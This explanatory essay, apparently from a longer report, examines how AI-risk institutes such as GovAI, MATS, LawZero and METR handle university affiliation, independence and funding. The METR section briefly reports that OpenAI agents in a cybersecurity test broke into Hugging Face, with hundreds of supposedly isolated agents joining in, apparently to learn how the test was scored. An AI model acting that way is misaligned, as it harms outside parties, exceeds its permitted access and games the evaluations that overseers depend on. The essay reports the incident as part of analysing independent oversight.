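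Universities often want "damage to reputation" to be a ground for ending the affiliation. An AI-risk institute should resist this, because a report that angers a company or a government could count as damage even if every word is true. If the university insists, the agreement should require it to give written reasons and allow the institute 60 days to respond. It should also bar the university from ending the affiliation over a publication unless the publication breaks agreed research standards.

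The agreement also needs a timetable for separating. The terms below would suit most institutes:

| What is shared | What happens at the end |
|---|---|
| Name and logo | The institute removes them from its website within 30 days, but leaves old reports unchanged |
| Papers in progress | Authors list the university if it supported the work before the link ended |
| Students | They keep their supervisors, office space and data until they finish, and the university guarantees their place |
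| Joint appointees | Both employers tell them in writing, at the start of the notice period, which job remains and at what pay |
| Visitors | They complete the stay they were promised |
| Grants | The funder's rules decide who keeps them, and neither side blocks a transfer |
| Code and data | Each side keeps a copy of joint work, except for confidential material |
| Email and web addresses | The university forwards messages for a year |

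Students need the most protection because they have the least power to negotiate. A student's data may be stored on the institute's computers and depend on access that a company gave only to the institute. The institute should promise continued access in writing, or steer students towards projects they could finish without it.

If the institute's exemption from the H-1B cap depends on the affiliation agreement, staff with H-1B visas should speak to an immigration lawyer as soon as the notice period begins.

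The two sides should also agree on a short public statement. Without one, outsiders will guess at the reason, and some will think the link still exists.

### Whether the institute keeps its independence

The usual argument for affiliation without hosting has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A link with a respected university makes an institute more credible.
2. The link gives the university no control over the institute.
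3. The institute therefore gains standing and keeps its independence.

The claim about credibility is partly true, but some of it depends on a misunderstanding. People listened to Soon because they thought he worked for Harvard. Andrew Hoffman, a professor at the University of Michigan, told The Chronicle of Higher Education that without the name, Soon was "nobody". An institute that describes its link honestly will correct this kind of mistake, so it should expect to gain less credibility than Soon did.

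The claim about control is true of formal powers, such as the power to close the institute, but a university can still attach conditions to the use of its name. In The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Takes Aggressive Stance on Campus*, a Harvard representative says that student groups registering under the university's name "give up a little bit of the autonomy", but promises that Harvard won't interfere with what they publish. A university can also change the conditions later. Benda reports in *Iowa State’s new trademark guidelines require student organizations to change names* that student groups at Iowa State University lost the right to use its trademarked words in their names. An institute with a signed contract is better protected than a student club, but only until the contract expires.

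The two premises also conflict. A university's name is informative largely because the university selects its own researchers, so the less control it has over an institute, the less that institute deserves the credibility it gets from the name.

An institute can partly avoid this by naming the specific checks. A reader learns more from "the university's ethics board approved this study" or "two of the five authors are professors there" than from a crest. The university then has some control, but only over particular decisions that the institute has agreed to share.

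Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow unless formal control were the only threat to independence, and there are good reasons to think it isn't.

An institute can come to depend so heavily on the link that the university has power over it even if the agreement grants none. Some staff will have joined for the adjunct posts, and some donors will have given because of the university's name. An affiliated institute could leave its university far more easily than the Future of Humanity Institute could have left Oxford, but its staff might be just as reluctant to give up the name.

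**Self-censorship.** If an AI company pays for a new computer science building at the partner university, an institute choosing between a study of that company and a study of its rival may choose the rival without being asked. This is hard to measure because a study that never began leaves no record. A small institute whose agreement is about to expire has more reason to be careful than Soon had. His case suggests that researchers at a respected institution can defy its views, since the Smithsonian publicly rejected his conclusions on climate and still kept him on its staff. But he had his own funders, and his employer defended his right to publish.

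In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field become more similar over time, whether or not this makes them more effective. Organisations give in to pressure from those they depend on, copy others that seem successful when their own goals are unclear, and hire people whose shared professional training gives them the same ideas about how to work. All of this could happen to an AI-risk institute that shares staff with a university. Its aims are hard to measure, so counting journal papers is tempting, and professors will tend to hire people with doctorates like their own. After ten years, it might be a good but ordinary research centre that no longer does the unusual or urgent work its founders wanted.

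An institute usually benefits from adopting a university's research ethics or accounting standards, and the Future of Humanity Institute suffered partly because it was so unlike the rest of its faculty. The danger is that an institute will also copy the university's choice of research questions.

### Several partners, short terms and reserves

An institute can reduce these dangers by having several university partners, agreeing to short terms and keeping money in reserve.

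An institute with several partners is harmed less if one university leaves. Suppose it has three links, each with a 10% chance of ending in a given year, for unrelated reasons. The chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. However, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% for a single partner, so the institute will have to cope with separations more often. The calculation fails if the reasons are related. For example, a scandal at the institute could drive away all three partners at once.

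Short terms stop a link from becoming permanent without anyone reviewing it. But they can make self-censorship worse, because an institute that must renew every year always needs the university's agreement soon. A term of three to five years is a better compromise. The two sides should decide on renewal a year before the term ends, so that a refusal gives the other side a year's notice.

Reserves let the institute say no. The right amount depends on what the university supplies. Take an invented institute that would have to spend $35,000 a year on journals and ethics review, $80,000 on students and $200,000 on the other halves of two professors' salaries if its partner left:

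1. The yearly cost is $35,000 + $80,000 + $200,000 = $315,000.
2. Two years' cover would take 2 × $315,000 = $630,000.

That is a lot for a small institute, but if the professors would stay at the university anyway, the institute could leave out their salaries and cut the reserve to $230,000. The institute can protect itself against losing the university's name only by building a record of its own, and it should put its own name first on the work that best shows its quality.

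These measures work best against dependence and direct pressure. They do much less to stop an institute from coming to resemble its partner universities, because three universities may share the same ideas about what counts as good research, and even a well-funded institute can copy them. To prevent that, the institute needs some staff and board members from outside academia, such as engineers or former officials, with real influence over which projects it takes on.

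Self-censorship is the hardest to guard against. Before signing or renewing, the board could write down the finding that would most embarrass the university, such as evidence that a major donor to its computer science department had misreported a safety test. It should then ask the researchers privately whether they would publish that finding a month before the renewal decision. If several of them hesitate, the link is already affecting the research, regardless of the contract's terms on control.

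## What independent AI-risk institutes have gained and lost

AI-risk institutes seem to have gained most from university affiliations in their first years. GovAI and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, both began under a university's name, dropped it and then grew much larger. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, became one of the most cited organisations in the field without a university affiliation.

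It is tempting to compare the institutes that have a university link with those that don't, but universities prefer strong partners, so the comparison would mislead. Suppose there are ten strong institutes and ten weak ones. Over ten years, 80% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones will survive, whatever any university does. Universities link up with eight of the strong ones and two of the weak ones:

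1. Of the ten linked institutes, 8 × 80% + 2 × 30% = 7 survive.
2. Of the other ten, 2 × 80% + 8 × 30% = 4 survive.

The linked institutes do much better, even though the links had no effect. Real cases are even harder to interpret because interest in AI grew so fast after 2022 that many competent institutes would have grown anyway, and those that failed early left few records. Nobody has assigned university links at random, so a case can show how a link worked and what happened when it ended, but not how the institute would have done without it.

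### GovAI's departure from Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe started its forerunner at Yale in 2016. In 2018 GovAI became part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford.

In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI company. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, Oxford said he could not hold a dual appointment, and that the centre's status at the university depended on his having one. The announcement gives no reason for the refusal. A university might reasonably object if the head of one of its centres worked for a company the centre studied.

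GovAI decided to become an independent nonprofit, which it had already considered because it expected much less administration and more freedom to start new activities. Most of its members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks by then. Oxford's decision may therefore have mainly affected when GovAI left.

The case still shows that when a centre's status depends on one person's post, the university can end that status by making a decision about that person. Other institutes could avoid this weakness with an agreement that names a deputy who already holds a university post, or that gives the institute a year to find a new director.

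GovAI left the University of Oxford gradually. When it relaunched, it was still in Oxford, in the same building as FHI. Its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was also a research fellow at FHI and led the AI governance team there. Other FHI staff had needed the university's approval to take part. These overlapping posts let GovAI keep its people while it set up its own administration.

It also took GovAI about three years to become legally independent. At first its fiscal sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that provided the legal body through which GovAI received and spent money. The rules GovAI published during this period put it under the authority of the sponsor's trustees, by then at a body called Effective Ventures. GovAI's own board could only advise, though GovAI promised to follow the board's recommendations. GovAI describes 2025 as its first full year as an independent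 organisation.

A new institute can copy this arrangement to hire staff without first setting up a charity, a payroll and a board. But a sponsor that holds the money and makes the final decisions has much the same power as a host university. It can also bring its own problems. Britain's charity regulator, for example, opened an inquiry into Effective Ventures after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose foundation had been one of the charity's funders.

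### What GovAI gained by leaving

In the 2021 annual report, Garfinkel wrote that leaving Oxford had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and developing programmes. GovAI had raised $3.8 million for the next few years. It planned to use this flexibility to run an annual conference, award research prizes and work more with policymakers, while keeping its main research largely the same. Garfinkel also thanked FHI and Oxford for providing "an excellent initial home".

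An annual report is partly an appeal to donors, so it was likely to present the move favourably, but FHI's experience supports its account. Both organisations had worked in the same faculty, on related subjects and with some of the same funders. In 2022 GovAI was advertising for research fellows and a chief of staff, while the Faculty's hiring freeze was shrinking FHI. This is the closest the field has to a controlled comparison of hosting and independence, but it is very imperfect, because FHI had quarrels with Oxford that GovAI may not have had, and because governments soon wanted advice on AI policy far more than philosophy.

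GovAI relaunched with a core team of ten, including Dafoe as president. By late 2026, its *Team* page listed 60 people, about 50% more than FHI had at its peak. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that its spending almost doubled in a year to $11.9 million. Applications for its three-month fellowships rose from 9,700 to 18,000. It had room for about 80 fellows, so fewer than one applicant in 200 got a place. GovAI clearly doesn't need Oxford's name to attract young researchers, though it may have in 2018.

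GovAI's accounts show the financial cost of independence. About 20% of its spending in 2025, or $2.4 million, went on facilities and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out a new office. Another 20% or so paid for lawyers, accountants, other contractors, events and travel. GovAI has also had to build departments that a university already has. Its staff page lists a general counsel, three people with "hiring" in their job titles and three in people operations.

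GovAI can afford this because donors have been generous, but that makes it dependent on them. Losing its largest donor might stop it from hiring, which Oxford can no longer do. According to the rules from the sponsorship period, most of GovAI's money had come from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving was still among the main funders in 2025, along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

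In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London so that it could hold more events and be closer to the people it advises. It now has offices in London and Washington, and is legally an American nonprofit with a British subsidiary. GovAI evidently valued being near two governments more than being near a university.

### The objection about DeepMind

Oxford would not let Dafoe hold two posts. Once GovAI had left, it could let him lead the centre and work for DeepMind at the same time, and its announcement said he would continue as co-leader. A reader who commented on GovAI's announcement thought this created a severe conflict of interest. The argument went roughly as follows:

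1. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet.
2. Regulation of AI companies can affect Alphabet's share price.
3. GovAI's research agenda included the regulation of AI companies.
4. A co-leader employed by DeepMind therefore had a conflict of interest over anything that GovAI did, or avoided doing, on regulation.

The commenter originally added that Alphabet was legally obliged to try to maximise its share price. He later withdrew this as "somewhere between inaccurate and wrong", but maintained the rest. He was right that the argument holds without it, because employees usually have reasons not to harm their employer, whatever the company owes its shareholders.

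GovAI agreed that the issue was important but said it had not yet decided how to manage it. It expected people to withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict of interest, for instance if GovAI published a ranking of how responsible AI companies were. It also wanted a board with no majority from industry, policy or academia. GovAI described most of its policy work as fairly cautious and said it had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation.

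That last point does little to answer the objection, which also covered what GovAI avoided doing. A company that fears regulation may be content with an institute that takes no position on it. Similarly, recusal can keep a DeepMind employee out of the decision about a ranking, but it has no effect if nobody proposes the ranking because a senior colleague would find it awkward.

GovAI's later arrangements addressed more of the objection. At the relaunch, Dafoe became president, an advisory role, and Garfinkel ran the organisation. GovAI then published rules that gave the director the final say on most decisions. Anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest had to withdraw from the decision, and anyone with a strong one could not offer an opinion either. GovAI also said it did not "currently" accept donations from for-profit organisations. The commenter wanted a permanent rule, because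 an institute that might one day ask a company for money already has a reason to please it.

GovAI's site now lists Dafoe as one of 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows, four of whom work at Google DeepMind, and he isn't on the board. The original conflict is therefore much smaller. But GovAI advises AI companies on their safety rules, so it still has to stay independent of companies whose cooperation it needs.

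The board may have drifted from the 2021 plan. Three of its four members work at universities: Jeffrey Ding at George Washington University, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge, and Helen Toner at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Academics now hold a majority if Toner counts as one, but GovAI could reasonably classify her under policy because she runs a policy centre.

### GovAI's present ties with Oxford

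Oxford now has another centre on the same subject, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), which is in the Oxford Martin School, not the faculty that closed FHI. GovAI and AIGI are separate organisations but share several people.

The most important is Robert Trager, who is co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), GovAI's lead on international governance, and a senior research fellow at Oxford's school of government, according to AIGI's *Robert Trager* page. Ben Garfinkel runs GovAI, and Oxford Martin School's *Ben Garfinkel* page also lists him as a postdoctoral researcher. That title usually means a junior, full-time research job, so readers can't tell from it how he divides his time. Elias Groll, GovAI's senior research editor, is an AIGI research affiliate.

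The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists Dafoe as a visiting fellow, so he has an Oxford title again. This is consistent with the university's refusal to let him direct a centre while working for DeepMind, because a visiting fellow doesn't control a centre's budget or choose its staff. An institute whose university refuses a joint appointment should ask whether a visiting title would be enough.

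When researchers work for more than one institution, it is hard to say which institution did what. GovAI's annual report lists a survey of experts on safety thresholds for advanced AI systems, and says that GovAI's Jonas Freund led it with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) attributes the findings to "our researchers". Both descriptions are fair, since Trager was a co-author and works for both GovAI and the Initiative. But a donor who added the two publication lists together would count the survey twice.

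Public descriptions of these ties also go out of date. Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* page lists him as a GovAI board member, but GovAI's site lists him only as an affiliate. The philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher at AIGI, appears on GovAI's board in the report for 2025 but not on its list in late 2026. Anyone assessing such a tie may need to check both institutions' sites and ask the institutions if the sites differ.

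Oxford has gained from the new arrangement too. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about £4.25 million over four years for a technical programme at AIGI, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford* page. The grant pays for postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. Seven new doctoral students joined AIGI that autumn.

The two organisations now divide the work sensibly. AIGI can supervise people for an Oxford doctorate, which GovAI can't award. GovAI can open an office in Washington or run a three-month fellowship without a faculty's approval. People who hold posts at both organisations give GovAI access to academic colleagues. If Oxford withdrew those posts, GovAI would lose some of their time but none of its money. Its position is much safer than in 2021, when the centre's status depended on a single appointment.

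### MATS and the Stanford name

MATS trains people for AI safety research by pairing them with experienced mentors for about three months. It began in late 2021 as SERI MATS, named after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group of Stanford faculty and students. Its founders could use Stanford's famous name for a little-known programme, although much of its purpose was to introduce people to the research community in Berkeley, an hour away.

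Open Philanthropy paid two nonprofits, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and AI Safety Support, to collaborate with the Stanford group. Stanford did not hold the programme's money in any of the grants below.

| Funder and date | Cohort | Recipient | Partner named in the grant | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, November 2021 | First | BERI | Stanford initiative | $195,000 |
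| Open Philanthropy, April 2022 | Second | BERI | Stanford initiative | $1,008,127 |
| Open Philanthropy, November 2022 | Third | BERI | Stanford initiative | $2,047,268 |
| Open Philanthropy, June 2023 | Fourth | BERI | Stanford initiative | $428,942 |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Fourth | AI Safety Support | Stanford initiative | $1,240,840 |
| Open Philanthropy, after June 2023 | Later work | BERI | AI Safety Support | $2,641,368 |

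The first five rows total about $4.9 million. MATS had a university's name without the kind of university administration that had delayed FHI's grants, which is probably the most convenient arrangement for a new programme.

The combination could also confuse people. An applicant who saw "Stanford" might have assumed that the university selected the mentors or would issue a credential. An agreed description, such as "a programme run by an independent nonprofit with members of a Stanford research group", would have made the link clear.

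The programme soon dropped "SERI" from its name. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) calls it "MATS, formerly SERI MATS" and describes its fourth cohort, which had 60 participants and 15 mentors. Only 30% were students, and 13% already had a doctorate. Most participants were therefore not choosing between MATS and a course at their own university, and a programme that awarded no degree could suit them well.

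MATS now describes itself as independent, and its name no longer refers to the Stanford initiative, though its chief executive, Ryan Kidd, once did research for the initiative. In 2026 MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three. Fellows in its first autumn cohort were to receive $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. A summer cohort now has around 120 fellows and 100 mentors, with many more mentors per fellow than in 2023.

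MATS now relies on its own record and its mentors' reputation instead of Stanford's. It says that it has supported over 500 researchers since 2021, that they have co-written more than 160 papers with 7,800 citations, and that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. It advertises mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other well-known organisations. Someone who wants a job at one of these probably values a mentor from there more than the Stanford name. Relying on these mentors also means that a programme meant to make AI safer depends partly on the goodwill of the companies building AI.

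The record is impressive, but it can't show how much of the alumni's success MATS caused. MATS selects people who already want to work on AI safety, and many of them might have found such jobs anyway. According to an analysis of MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, answering was voluntary, the 123 replies came mostly from successful or engaged alumni, and their opinions of what MATS did for them are not a controlled estimate of its effect. A better test would follow applicants who narrowly got a place and compare them with those who narrowly missed one.

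Such a test still would not measure the value of Stanford's name. That would require knowing who applied in 2021 and 2022 because of the name, and whether the first donors and mentors would have agreed without it. The name plausibly mattered most before MATS had alumni to point to, and by the fourth cohort MATS could do without it.

### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

BERI is a nonprofit that helps universities, which reverses the usual relationship. The AI researcher Andrew Critch founded it in 2017 to support university groups that work on existential risk. It assisted groups including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and FHI.

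A body like BERI can give a professor's group some of the flexibility of an independent institute while the group keeps its access to the university's students and name. If a professor needs a software engineer for three months, the university may require a job description, a pay grade and an open competition, and the project could be over before anyone is hired. Such a body can hire the engineer as a contractor within days and let the professor direct the work. It can buy a computer or pay for a workshop in the same way.

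An outside nonprofit can ease some of the difficulties of being hosted by a university, for example by paying a contractor, but the university stays in control. As FHI's case shows, the nonprofit can't give anyone a university post during a hiring freeze or stop a faculty from closing an institute.

It is also fair to object that a friendly outside charity could help a professor avoid the university's rules for hiring and purchasing, which are slow partly to prevent favouritism and misuse of funds. A group should tell its department about the help it receives, and nobody who benefits personally from a payment should request it.

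BERI gained little prestige from its partners, because most of its work did not show in their papers. It did gain a useful job that few others were doing. Its position between donors and universities also made it a natural recipient for the MATS money. Open Philanthropy's awards to BERI for MATS in the table, including the later grants, total $6.3 million. A small nonprofit that is good at administration can thus become important to a field without publishing any research.

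### Links through one professor: ALLFED and LawZero

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war that blocks out sunlight. Its position resembles that of an AI-risk institute because it is small and donor-funded, and works on unlikely disasters that ordinary university departments rarely study. David Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED in 2017 and leads it, is also a professor of mechanical engineering at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand.

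Denkenberger's post connects ALLFED to students, academic colleagues and a university library at almost no cost. It also helps that the post is in mechanical engineering, because a proposal as eccentric-sounding as turning wood into food after a nuclear war is easier to take seriously when an engineering professor has calculated how fast factories could be converted.

However, the link is mainly his. He previously worked at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, and when he moved to New Zealand, ALLFED's closest academic tie moved too. An institute that depends on one professor can lose its university access when that professor changes jobs for unrelated reasons. If that happened, ALLFED would still exist as a legal entity, unlike GovAI in 2021. It would only have to find another professor, though that might be hard in a field with so few.

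LawZero, in Montreal, has the same kind of link through a far more famous professor. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who teaches at the Université de Montréal, launched it in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. Mila, which Bengio also founded, helped it get started. LawZero is trying to build AI systems that explain and predict but don't pursue goals of their own, and Bengio hopes they could act as a check on more dangerous systems.

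Few of LawZero's donors probably gave because of the Université de Montréal. Bengio is one of the most cited scientists in the world, and he had already chaired an international report on AI safety that some 30 governments supported. As Huber's experiment with a Nobel laureate suggests, someone this prominent probably matters more than his employer. His professorship still has practical value, because it keeps him close to doctoral students and gives him a position that does not depend on LawZero's success.

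An institute with a famous founder must still decide what it would be without him. Bengio can't review every experiment at LawZero, and he also teaches, advises governments and speaks in public. LawZero is too new for anyone to know whether it has used his reputation well. It will have done so if, in a few years, people trust its results because they have checked them.

Most institutes can't recruit a researcher of Bengio's standing, and his case is weak evidence of what an ordinary professor would bring. It is also the clearest example of the selection problem. If LawZero succeeds, the reason may be its university tie, its $30 million, or having one of the best researchers in the field, and we couldn't tell which by studying LawZero alone.

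### METR's standing without a university

METR has no formal academic affiliation. It began as a team led by Beth Barnes at the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, where it tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The team became a separate organisation at the end of 2023. Its reputation depends on access to AI models, methods that others can examine, and a record of publishing its findings.

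In early 2023 the team tested GPT-4 for OpenAI and Claude for Anthropic before the companies released them. The team was small and new and had no academic titles to offer, but it knew how to turn a chatbot into an agent that could attempt tasks on a computer, which few others had tried. Outsiders took the companies' willingness to work with the team as a sign that it was worth listening to. This legitimacy was also borrowed, but from the companies rather than a university.

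METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which compares AI models with people in four steps:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each task takes them.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

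If the curve crosses 50% at one hour, the model should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The tasks are tidier than most real work, so this doesn't mean the model can do half of anyone's job. But the number is easy to understand, and METR publishes enough about its methods for critics to argue over the choice of tasks and the shape of the curve. Governments and AI companies cite the number regularly. Because readers can examine the result this closely, a university's name could add little to it.

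METR has also published results that few people expected. In a 2025 experiment, it randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced software developers. The developers had predicted that AI would make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools. The sample was small and the tools have improved greatly since. Still, an organisation that only wanted to exaggerate the power of AI would have had little reason to publish this, so the result gave even sceptics of AI risk grounds to trust METR more.

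METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on both its access and its record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI published its own report the same day, but the public had an obvious reason to want an account from someone OpenAI did not employ.

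An investigator can't study the agents' messages and reasoning unless the company provides them, so a professor without that access could not have written the report, even at a famous university. Dependence on this access is also METR's greatest weakness. A company that dislikes its findings can stop cooperating, much as a university can end an affiliation, but without a year's notice. METR has not charged companies for its evaluations, which removes one reason to please them, but it has accepted free access and computing credits. An institute that follows METR's example should publish the terms of access and work with several companies, so that no single company can silence it.

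METR's success doesn't prove that universities are unnecessary. METR entered a new field with few competitors, and it could show its skill by running a test. An institute that studies treaties or the ethics of AI can't show its skill that way, and readers may look at its authors' academic positions because they have little else to judge it by. Other groups may also have tried METR's approach, failed to get access to any model and closed without anyone noticing.

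### Academic status and official auditors

Formal qualifications could matter more to institutes that want to audit AI companies under the law. An institute considering Illinois's 2026 audit law or California's registry of auditors should read their eligibility rules before it offers a university anything in return for a title. An auditor most needs technical competence and independence from the company, and an affiliation is weak evidence of either. For example, an adjunct post in philosophy doesn't show that someone can test a model's ability to write malicious code.

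A university link could even count against an auditor. Suppose an institute shares two researchers with a computer science department, which pays half of each researcher's salary, and an AI company pays for the department's new laboratory. Even if the institute has taken no money from the company, a strict rule on financial interests might require it to keep both researchers off an audit of that company or explain the connection to the regulator. The institute should therefore ask its university partner for a list of relevant donors before it bids for an audit, and update the list every year.
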